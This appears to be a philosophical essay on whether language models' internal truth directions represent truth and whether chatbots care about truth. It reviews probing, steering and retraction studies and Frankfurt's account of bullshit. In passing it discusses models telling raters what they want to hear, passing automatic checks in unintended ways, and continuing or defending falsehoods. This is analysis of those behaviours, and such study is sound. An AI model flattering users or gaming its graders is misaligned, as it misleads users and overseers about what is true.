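Even if such a test favoured truth, with a probe ranking the right answer above the assistant's confident error, a critic could still argue that the direction isn't about truth because training produced it for another purpose. Better probes alone can't answer this objection, because it concerns where the direction comes from and what it takes for a feature to represent something.

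### The argument from origin

The argument runs as follows:

1. The feature exists because it lowers prediction loss.
2. A feature that exists for this reason represents only what aids prediction.
3. Therefore, the feature does not represent truth.

The claim that the feature was selected for prediction is plausible but not certain. In Ravfogel and colleagues' fully trained model, a truth direction appeared only when it helped to predict falsehoods, but their simpler model also developed one as a by-product of storing facts. The argument would not apply to a by-product, but a by-product would also lack any function that could make it about truth.

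The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is ambiguous. It could mean that a feature represents only things that are useful for predicting text. But truth may be one of those things, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Or it could mean that a feature represents only which words will probably come next. The conclusion would then follow, but the premise would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

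Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two criticisms of language models, both of which seem to need the stronger meaning. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together pieces of language without reference to what they mean. Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. He allowed that it may contain knowledge, but only as an encyclopaedia does.

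Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, distinguishing true claims from false ones may be a good way to predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about natural selection, which favours whatever spreads an organism's genes but still produced humans who track the truth, at least on some subjects.

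The comparison is limited, however, because a false belief about which berries are poisonous harms an animal whatever other animals believe, whereas an error raises a language model's loss only when the text contradicts it. Suppose every textbook gives the human chromosome number as 48. A model that assigns 90% probability to the correct number, 46, and 10% to 48 has a loss of 2.3 each time a textbook states the number. If the probabilities are reversed, the loss is only 0.1. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards tracking the truth only to the extent that the text is accurate.

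Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They cite work in philosophy and evolutionary theory on conditions in which selection does little to favour true beliefs, or even favours having no beliefs. Selection would do little to favour a truth feature if the training text were almost entirely true, because the feature would then barely reduce the loss.

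### Representing what produces the text

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue against the broader claim that a system trained to predict the next word cannot represent the world. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so Goldstein and Levinstein consider several theories, based on information, causes, structure and function, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each.

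Research on the board game Othello gives an example of the evidence for this answer. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from its activations, and changing the encoded position changed which moves the model predicted. But a position in Othello determines exactly which moves are legal. The truth of a claim is more loosely connected to what an author will write, so representing it would help a model less with prediction.

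Levinstein and Herrmann suggest investigating which latent variables a model uses. These are unobserved quantities that help to predict observed ones. For example, someone predicting coin tosses might estimate the coin's bias. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looked for such variables in ordinary language models given sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines the probabilities of the next symbol and the next state. An ideal observer would track the probability of each possible state, and the study calls this set of probabilities the belief state.

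A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. In a process that repeats A, B, A, C, the next symbol is always A after either B or C, but the symbol after that is C in the first case and B in the second. A model that represented only its prediction of the next symbol would represent both cases identically.

The researchers fitted linear probes to activations late in each sequence, using 1,000 positions for training and 4,000 for testing. The probes recovered the belief states. As a control, the researchers compared the probes' fit with the fit expected if the models tracked only next-token probabilities. In one case they correctly found nothing in the activations beyond these probabilities, which suggests the comparison can detect when a model represents only its next prediction.

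This result is evidence against the stronger meaning of premise 2. However, the hidden state belongs to the process that generates the symbols, so in ordinary text its closest counterpart is the author, not the world the author describes. The result is therefore at least as consistent with a feature for source reliability or a truthful persona as with a feature for truth.

### What training selects a feature for

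In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes the things a process selects from the properties it selects them for. His example is a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through layers of smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, not their colour. If we painted the small balls red, they would still fall through.

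Training selects features by keeping changes to the weights that lower the loss. A feature that scores "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Australia" matches both the truth and what reliable authors write. To find out which property training selects it for, we can suppose that reliable authors all made the same mistake. A feature that matched their words would still lower the loss, while one that matched the truth would raise it. On this test, training selects the feature for matching authors' words, which is like the balls' size, and its match with the truth is incidental, like their colour.

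But truth helps to explain why a feature learned from some authors works on others, whereas the colour of the balls explains nothing about why they fall. Authors write that Paris is in France because it is, and that fact helps to explain both the pages from which the model learned the claim and the new page it is predicting. Selection can also favour something for more than one effect in a chain, as it favoured hearts both for pumping blood and for delivering oxygen. So training might select a feature for matching the truth as well as for matching authors' words.

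Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske each developed the view that what a state represents depends on its function, which comes from the history that explains why the state exists. Dretske discussed a bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these point it downwards, towards the low-oxygen water it needs to survive. The magnets respond only to the magnetic field, so we could say that they represent the direction of the field. Millikan instead holds that they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because that is what the rest of the organism needs them to correspond to.

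The equivalent of the magnetic field for a truth direction is whether a claim matches what the model has stored, since the network has nothing else to check the claim against. An account based on what the feature responds to could therefore treat the direction as representing only agreement with memory.

On Millikan's approach, what the direction represents depends on what it must correspond to for the later layers to use it successfully. If they use it only to predict careful authors, it must correspond to what careful authors write. But they might also use it to predict liars, who assert what the direction marks as false, and debunkers, who go on to correct a false claim. Truth would serve all these purposes, and so would what a truthful author would say, but no single actual author's words would. This approach therefore favours truth over source reliability, but not over the truthful persona.

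Suppose that a model trained on text up to 1950 represents "Humans have 48 chromosomes" as true, an error that all experts shared at the time. The model misrepresents the number if the direction's function is to match the truth, but it is working correctly if the function is to match what reliable authors write. The activation is the same in both cases, so no probe could determine which description is right.

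The case that a feature tracks truth is stronger for sums that nobody has written down. No author has written out 4,817 + 2,396, so training cannot have selected a feature for matching what an author wrote there. It can only have selected a procedure that worked on other sums, and the simplest explanation for that success is that the procedure added correctly. A defender of the deflationary reading could reply that the procedure predicts what an author would write, but a predictor should also learn the mistakes that authors typically make.

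Common arithmetic mistakes could help test whether a feature tracks truth or what authors write. If the correct sum is 7,213, someone who forgets to carry from the tens column will get 7,113. The answer 7,313 is just as far off, but people probably give it less often. A feature for what authors write should be higher for 7,113 than for 7,313, while a feature for truth should be about equally low for both. The experimenter would first have to check that the model adds reliably, because its own errors could produce the same difference.

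Post-training adds further selection. Herrmann and Levinstein say that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, so it can select for what raters accept. When developers reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as the correct result of a calculation, training selects for correctness more directly. Truth directions exist before post-training, so post-training could give them a new function but could not explain their origin.

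### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein focus on what a representation does now rather than how it arose. They look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to help determine the output. They propose four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet these to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions whose answers we expect the model to know. If it contains degrees of confidence, we should grade them with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and true beliefs better explain why models succeed. But testing accuracy requires settled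 facts, so researchers can't use claims about free will or string theory.

Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false, and its confidence should not change if we reword the sentence. The representation must also apply to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence alone is weak evidence that a representation encodes truth, because Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained for consistency across negation usually just detected the word "not".

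Uniformity requires that researchers can read the representation in the same way on different subjects. A direction that marked truth in statements about cities but falsehood in statements about numbers would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the requirement as practical and dependent on the available methods. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for logically more complex sentences. The representation could still count as uniform if researchers had a rule for choosing which layer to read.

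The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we steer its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. But beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals, so true beliefs make a deceiver more convincing as well as an honest adviser more helpful.

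Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accuracy is not enough for belief, and give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. We could make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but these forecasts would not be his beliefs, because he uses his own predictions when he buys stocks.

Language models, too, can contain information that they don't use for prediction. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also studied models reading sequences from hidden Markov models. In some early layers, a probe recovered the belief state well, but replacing the activations did not change the predictions as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, this intervention failed entirely even though the probe fitted well.

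Work on retraction, in which a model admits that its previous answer was wrong, provides evidence that models use directions resembling truth directions. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tended to stand by answers that their activations represented as correct and to retract those represented as incorrect, even when the representation was wrong. Steering the activations towards "correct" suppressed retraction, and steering them towards "incorrect" strongly promoted it. Influencing retraction is closer to the role of a belief than changing a TRUE or FALSE verdict is, because the model acts on the representation.

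The study also bears on a condition that Herrmann and Levinstein take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. They consider the condition redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. But we can identify these errors only once we know what the direction represents. A wrong answer marked as correct is a misrepresentation if the direction is about truth, though the mark may be accurate if the direction is about what the assistant will defend.

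### Applying the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to language models. They used linear probes, with controls, on the activation vector at each layer and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. They found moderate coherence, which they measured by testing probes across datasets and by using calibrated probes, whose scores should match how often statements are true. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which they count as uniformity. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads.

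Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalist accounts identify a belief by the role it plays, so evidence that the model uses the direction matters a great deal. A change in behaviour meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard only if it is the change that a new belief should produce, since steering along a persona direction would also change behaviour. The uniformity result is open to the same doubt as Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which may only combine several narrow features.

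Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can identify stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on locating a direction. It treats a belief as a latent variable that any single output may reflect only noisily, and infers it from a model's responses to different prompts. It tests models on screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models in such settings. This supports the idea that models have something belief-like, but it does not show that a truth direction encodes it.

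### Which rival features could pass

The table shows how features with other contents would do on the four standards.

| Content | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | Fails on many negated statements | Fails when a claim and its denial are both likely | Could pass | Could affect output, but not as a belief should |
| Widely believed | Good on familiar facts, poor on obscure ones | Can fail on combined claims | Passes only where people have opinions | Could pass |
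| Source reliability | Good on bare statements, poor in misleading passages | Fails if the source outweighs the claim | Could pass | Could pass |
| Truthful persona | Passes where such authors are right | Passes if their beliefs are coherent | Could pass if one persona covers all subjects | Could pass |

A coherence test can help detect a direction that tracks majority belief rather than truth. Suppose 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, but only 20% believe both. Such a direction would mark each claim as true but their conjunction as false, which is incoherent.

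Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a property such as "true and commonly believed" would pass a coherence test based on negation, because the probability that a sentence has the property and the probability that it lacks it add up to one. But a probe scores the negated sentence, which may also lack the property. If a claim is true but few people believe it, neither the claim nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so both should get a low score. The property would pass only if the model treated plain and negated sentences differently. Testing probes on obscure facts could therefore rule out some of the alternatives to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann list.

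Tests of accuracy and coherence cannot rule out that a feature represents the beliefs of a truthful persona rather than truth. Those beliefs match the truth on any facts settled enough to use in an accuracy test. If they are also coherent, the feature will pass the coherence test too.

The use standard could at least show whether the beliefs belong only to a character, as the persona selection model allows. An experimenter could have a model play a swindler who must know a painting's true value to cheat its owner, and then steer the model's representation of that value. If the swindler's offers changed accordingly, the model would be relying on the representation even when it was not speaking as a truthful author.

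## Whether tracking truth for prediction is caring about truth

A language model could represent truth accurately and rely on it without caring about truth in any way that should make us trust what it writes. A swindler, for example, relies on a painting's true value to cheat its owner. "Caring" can mean several things, so critics who call chatbots indifferent to truth and researchers who find truth directions in them could both be right.

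### Four senses of caring about truth

The senses that matter here are, roughly in order of how much they demand:

1. Registration. Some state of the speaker differs according to whether a claim is true.
2. Control. That state affects what the speaker says.
3. Governance. Truth is the standard for what the speaker accepts, so learning that a claim is false is a reason to drop it.
4. Valuing. The speaker wants to get things right for its own sake, and not only for what the truth brings.

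Control requires more than a correlation between what someone says and what is true. People who repeat whatever sounds plausible will say more truths than falsehoods, because plausible claims are usually true. To measure control, we would have to change what the speaker takes to be true and keep everything else the same:

control = P(says s | takes s to be true) − P(says s | takes s to be false).

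Someone who always says what they think scores 1, someone who always says the opposite scores −1, and someone who ignores the truth scores 0. In steering experiments, researchers try to shift a model along this scale by pushing an activation along a truth direction.

Governance comes from a debate about what distinguishes belief from other attitudes. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, he meant partly that we assess beliefs as true or false, and partly that saying you believe something is a qualified way of asserting it. Later philosophers use the phrase for a single feature that sets belief apart. For example, believing that snow is black is a mistake in a way that imagining it is not.

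J. David Velleman at first took the aim of belief fairly literally. Vermaire quotes his formula from 2000, on which believing a claim means regarding it as true "with the aim of thereby accepting a truth". But many beliefs come from perception, without anyone pursuing a goal, so Shah and Velleman's *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) replaces the aim with two conditions. A belief responds to evidence in ways that tend to lead to the truth, and it is correct if and only if it is true. An assumption meets neither condition, because we adopt it when it is useful to an inquiry or argument and keep it only while it stays useful.

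Any mechanism that tracks the truth meets Shah and Velleman's first condition, whether or not it involves an agent with intentions. The mechanism doesn't have to be perfectly sensitive to evidence, since wishful thinking sometimes influences beliefs. The second condition is separate because how a process works doesn't necessarily determine how its results ought to turn out.

Some philosophers would weaken or reject these conditions. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that belief has no standard of its own, and that any rules about what to believe come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* accepts that evidence constrains belief but denies that this gives belief an aim. If either view is right, governance is little more than responding to evidence, and a neural network could achieve it more easily.

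Valuing truth goes beyond having beliefs that aim at it, since someone who found truth merely useful could still have such beliefs. The encyclopedia entry separates the value of true beliefs from the aim of belief, and notes that true beliefs are at least useful because they help us satisfy our desires and avoid danger. Williams later wrote a book about the value of truth, *Truth and Truthfulness*. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought we might lose everything if we lost our sense of this value.

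### Four people who use the truth

We can test these senses on people who use the truth for something other than telling it. One bookmaker takes £600 in bets on one horse and £400 on another. He keeps £50 and divides the other £950 among the people who backed the winner, so he earns the same whichever horse wins. He has to record the stakes correctly, but he doesn't need to know which horse is faster. A second bookmaker offers fixed odds before any bets come in, so he has to judge the horses. If he learns that the favourite is lame, he will change its odds.

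Both bookmakers want only money, but each adjusts his beliefs to fit the truth about the things his income depends on. Someone can therefore care about truth in this sense on one subject but not on another. Pretraining resembles the first bookmaker's business, because the loss depends on what authors write and not directly on whether they are right. Knowing about the horses might still help the first bookmaker predict the bets of well-informed gamblers, just as knowing the facts helps a model predict what careful authors will write.

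A con artist selling a forged painting must know that it is a forgery. If he learned that it was genuine, he would stop offering it at a bargain price. So he adjusts his beliefs to fit the truth, but the falsehood of "this is genuine" gives him no reason to stop saying it. To be honest, he would also have to let the truth guide what he says.

Suppose a novelist writes as a boy who believes his father is away on business, when the father is in prison. She has to keep the truth in mind to give the boy the right mistakes and the reader the right clues. Shah and Velleman distinguish judging that something is so from affirming it without regard to whether it is true, which they call story-telling or conjecture. Nobody could correct the novel by pointing out where the father is. But if the novelist learned that the prison she describes had closed before the story begins, she would revise her own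 belief about it and might revise the book.

The last case is a scientist who works only for prizes but drops her hypothesis if an experiment shows that it is false. Shah and Velleman's account suggests that she is responding to the falsehood and not, as a critic might object, to the lost prize. They observe that when we ask whether to believe something, the question becomes whether it is true. A prize might make the scientist wish that her hypothesis were true, or pretend that it is, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. So even though she investigates only to win prizes, the evidence determines what she concludes.

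| Person | Registration | Control of what they say | Governance of what they accept | Valuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker offering fixed odds | Yes | Yes, through the odds | Yes | No |
| Con artist | Yes | Yes, often in reverse | Yes | No |
| Novelist | Yes | Yes, in either direction | Yes for her beliefs, no for the narrator's claims | Possibly |
| Scientist working for prizes | Yes | Yes, while truth wins prizes | Yes | No |

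An instrumental motive therefore rules out only valuing. The argument from origin can show that a truth feature exists because it helps prediction, but it doesn't settle whether there is governance. Governance doesn't guarantee honesty. If the scientist found an error in her prize-winning work, she would stop believing the result but might not tell anyone.

### The charge of indifference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", published in 1986 and as a book in 2005, distinguishes bullshit from lying by how each relates to the truth. Frankfurt describes the liar and the truth-teller as "playing on opposite sides, so to speak, in the same game" (quoted in Batista, 2020, *On Bullshit*). Both respond to the facts as they understand them, but the liar defies the authority of the truth, while the bullshitter pays no attention to it. Bullshit can be true, but only by luck, as Prospect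 notes.

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to chatbots in 2024 and concluded that ChatGPT is bullshit. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about his aims, and "soft" if he doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to whether its output is true, whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.

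The three philosophers acknowledge that the case for hard bullshit is more controversial. The argument is that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and that this function is something like an intention. If so, ChatGPT is trying to pass as a speaker with something to convey, whatever the content of its sentences.

Truth directions provide evidence against the charge that language models are indifferent to truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter takes no account of the truth, so changing what he takes to be true should not change what he says. Steering a model along a truth direction changes its verdicts and whether it retracts a wrong answer. If the direction encodes truth, truth has some control over the output, and the model is not indifferent in Frankfurt's sense. Hicks and his co-authors had already allowed that a chatbot might be right more often than chance, since true sentences are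 often likely ones. Steering tests whether truth also has control over the output, which that concession doesn't cover.

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, repeats the charge that language models bullshit but also suggests a way to test it. He imagines a friend who always understates how long he slept. If the friend says three hours, we can infer that he slept longer, because his lie depends on the truth and we know his habit. We could infer nothing if he had chosen the number only because it sounded low, since bullshit has no such connection to the truth.

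On this test, some false answers from language models are more like lies than bullshit. In Von Klinski and colleagues' quiz, for example, wrong answers earned points, so anyone who knew the rules could usually find the right answer to a two-option question by picking the option the model didn't choose. Landes could reply that most users don't know what in the text before an answer has influenced it, so they can't work backwards to the truth. That is a good reason for caution, but we can't work backwards from a liar's answers either if we don't know the liar's habits.

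Hicks and his co-authors have a better reply, which is that indifference concerns what a speaker is trying to do. A copywriter might look up a car's real fuel consumption because true figures sell cars, and would use invented figures if they sold just as well. The facts control the advertisement, but the copywriter doesn't care whether it is true. A politician who dodges a question by reciting carefully checked facts has less interest in the truth than his accuracy suggests. If these people are bullshitting, someone can bullshit even when the facts control what they say, so evidence from steering can't refute the charge.

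This reply requires giving up Frankfurt's claim that the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. It also relies more on the branch about design, because the branch about missing intentions covers too many cases. A speaking clock has no intentions and produces sentences that seem to state facts, but few people would call "the time is ten past three" bullshit. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that the clock's makers built it to give the right time. The charge against a chatbot would then depend on what its developers built it to do, which may change between pretraining and post-training.

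### Using the truth to continue a falsehood

The critics' best argument is that a model that has only been pretrained to predict text can use the same truth feature to continue an author's falsehoods as readily as truths. Llama seemed to do this after false statements in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment.

The measure of control shows how this differs from honesty. Suppose a claim must end in either the true word or one particular false word, and the model gives the true word probability p. If we changed which word the model takes to be true, and the probabilities moved with the change, control would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The first two rows of the table use the probabilities from the earlier example with reliable and careless authors.

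| What the model has inferred about the author | Probability of the true word | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Probably reliable, after three known truths | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Probably careless, after one known falsehood | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Right half the time, as if by guessing | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lies nine times in ten | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The same network would write like an honest person, a bullshitter or a liar, depending on whose text it is continuing, and its truth feature could be equally accurate in each case. Even a liar has to track the truth, since nobody can reliably say false things without some way of telling which things are false. Tracking can therefore rule out indifference in the sense of paying no attention to the truth, but it can't show honesty. A pure predictor doesn't even have the liar's settled opposition to the truth, because whether it writes true or false statements depends on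 the text.

A defender of the view that a predictor can care about truth can compare it to a novelist, who writes both honest characters and liars. We don't conclude from this that she has no view of the facts. Joshi and colleagues found that their small model represented both the true and the false answer whichever agent it was imitating, so a network might also keep a view of the facts while writing falsehoods. We could then learn little from what it writes about whether truth governs what it accepts.

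But we credit the novelist with beliefs because of what she does outside her novels, such as reading train timetables and correcting her friends. A pure predictor only produces continuations of text, so it never makes assertions of its own outside that task. Any evidence that truth governs something in it must therefore come from how its internal record of the facts changes.

That record responds to evidence while the model reads, though Schouten and colleagues' probes often responded about as much to irrelevant text. During training, the record changes when a different one would predict the text better. An error that every source repeats would survive training because it helps predict the text, so it looks more like one of Shah and Velleman's assumptions than a belief.

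The case of the prize-seeking scientist suggests a reply. If an institute kept only the research methods that win prizes, a scientist who applied one of them would still draw conclusions from the evidence. Likewise, training might select a procedure because it lowers the loss, while the procedure itself assesses each claim by something other than usefulness. This reply works well for sums that nobody has written down, since a network can reliably get those right only by adding.

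The reply is less convincing for memorised facts, because training keeps the fact itself, not just a method for finding it, when the fact helps with prediction. People also learn most of their geography from what others say, but truth governs those beliefs because people would give them up if they found good evidence against them. For truth to govern a network's memorised facts in the same way, the network would have to give them up even when the good evidence against them was rare in its training text. Krestnikov's experiments give little reason to expect this, since his models mostly failed to prefer a correct rule to a consistent false one that appeared equally often.

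Even a network whose record responded well to evidence might not meet Shah and Velleman's second condition, that falsehood makes the record incorrect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains such standards through chess, where a move counts as a chess move only because the rules apply to it. The only standard in pretraining is fit with the text, and by that standard repeating a textbook's error is not a mistake. But if Papineau is right that belief has no special standard of its own, the lack of one in a network doesn't show that the network has no beliefs.

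### What post-training rewards

Post-training could change the answer because it no longer rewards a model for continuing just any author's text. What it rewards instead depends on who or what grades the answers. Suppose human raters grade 100 answers and are wrong about the facts in ten of them. A model that always tells the truth gets 90 approvals, while a model that says whatever the raters believe gets 100. If an automatic check with a correct answer key grades the answers instead, the truthful model gets 100 and the other gets 90.

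The two models give identical answers to 90 of the questions, so their ordinary accuracy would look much the same. The other ten questions determine what training favours. Raters' rewards favour answers that convince people, so they can make Hicks and his co-authors' charge more accurate. The charge is weaker when an automatic check marks the answers, although a model might learn to pass the check in ways its developers didn't intend.

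Even a perfect answer key would leave the model in a position similar to the prize-seeking scientist's. The model might have learned to say what is true or to say what the key accepts, and its answers would be the same either way on any question the key gets right. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could let the model see that the key has the wrong answer to a particular question, and then have a user sincerely ask that question. If the model gave the user the right answer even though the key would mark it wrong, we would have some evidence that truth governs its assertions as well as its internal record.

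The quiz in which wrong answers earn points isn't a fair version of this test, because an honest person would also give wrong answers under those rules, without deceiving anyone. Honesty concerns what people say when they speak sincerely, so a test has to include a listener who wants the truth.

There is already some evidence of governance in chatbots. When a model retracts an answer that its activations represent as incorrect, it comes close to treating a claim's falsehood as a reason to drop it. However, the model may have learned that an assistant admits mistakes when questioned, in which case retracting is part of the role. The disposition is also easy to damage. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, a model trained on bad medical advice defended more than half of the false claims.

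*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) measures such dispositions through behaviour alone. It treats accurate and logically coherent beliefs, and helpful or harmless intentions, as character traits that a model may show more or less consistently. How consistently models showed coherent beliefs and certain intentions varied with their size, fine-tuning and prompting. But because the study defines belief and intention by behaviour, an assistant that cared about truth would have the same traits under its definitions as one that perfectly imitated caring about it.

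None of this shows that a model values truth. A model might write that it loves truth for its own sake because its developers rewarded such statements. A defender could reply that people also learn to value honesty through praise and blame, so a history of rewards doesn't rule out valuing truth. To judge whether people value truth, we look for sacrifices, such as a scientist publishing a correction even though she will lose a prize for it. The experiment with the faulty key would be a small step towards that kind of evidence.

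### The network, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot cares about truth in any of these senses, we also have to ask which entity cares. Chalmers (2025) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a system has a quasi-belief if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. A system that meets this definition may or may not have a real belief.

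Chalmers considers four candidates for what we talk to and settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. He rules out the model because it is only a set of numbers until hardware runs it. He also rules out a particular piece of hardware, because it serves many users at once and a provider may move a conversation between machines. The third candidate he rejects is a "virtual instance", one running copy of a model spread over several machines, because a provider can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace the speaker.

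Different senses of caring apply to a network and to a single conversation it runs. Suppose one network writes as an honest adviser in one conversation and as a con artist in another. The truth direction belongs to the network and could work the same way in both conversations. But its effect on the output differs, so a preference for telling the truth would belong to the adviser's conversation and not to the network.

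However, a thread differs from a character, because a user can ask the adviser to become a villain halfway through without interrupting the conversation's memory. Congdon objects that if a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, "quasi-belief" describes a prediction about the context more than a psychological state. He argues that each token depends only on the preceding context and the model's weights, so a thread may have no deeper unity.

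Chalmers's view can be compatible with the example of the villain, because an actor's lines also change completely when she takes on a new part, yet we would interpret her as still believing what she believed before. We might interpret the thread the same way if the adviser returned unchanged after the scene. Lampinen and colleagues' longer conversations are a harder case, because Gemma's representation of claims about chakras reversed along with its role. If the representation no longer marks those claims as false, the comparison with an actor who privately knows better is less apt.

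Chalmers admits that it also takes very little to have a quasi-belief. We can interpret a robot vacuum cleaner with a map as believing that a flat has a certain shape. Quasi-caring about truth would take similarly little, so finding it in an assistant shows less than it seems to. The concept still lets us ask whether an assistant reliably behaves as if truth governed its assertions, without first deciding whether it has a mind. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to face the question of real belief anyway.

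Chalmers has also argued on Twitter that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". If he is right, the assistant's concern for truth isn't a performance by something else. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports an exchange in which Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, questioned the distinction. He pointed out that the same network can continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth, and that it seems odd to say that the network realizes Kennedy. Post-training may make the assistant different, but Lindsey considers this an empirical question and says that much of the evidence suggests it doesn't.

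*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the AI assistant character fits the world better than the Kennedy character does. A model writing as Kennedy can't sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and its fluency in every common programming language is evidence that it isn't Kennedy. A model writing as an AI assistant encounters users, files and programs that behave as an AI assistant should expect. Training in such environments should therefore favour an accurate self-model, at least on points where the model receives evidence. A commenter on the essay objects that this argument still conflates the network with its characters, because the network could represent the situation correctly while a character misunderstands it.

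The essay is about what a model represents itself to be, but its argument also applies to other claims. If an assistant writes that a program works and the program then crashes, the correction comes from running the program, not from another author's opinion. Training on many such corrections would give truth a more direct role than pretraining does, but only on subjects where claims can be tested against the environment. An assistant that had learned to defer to the results of its code might still tell users what they wanted to hear about history.
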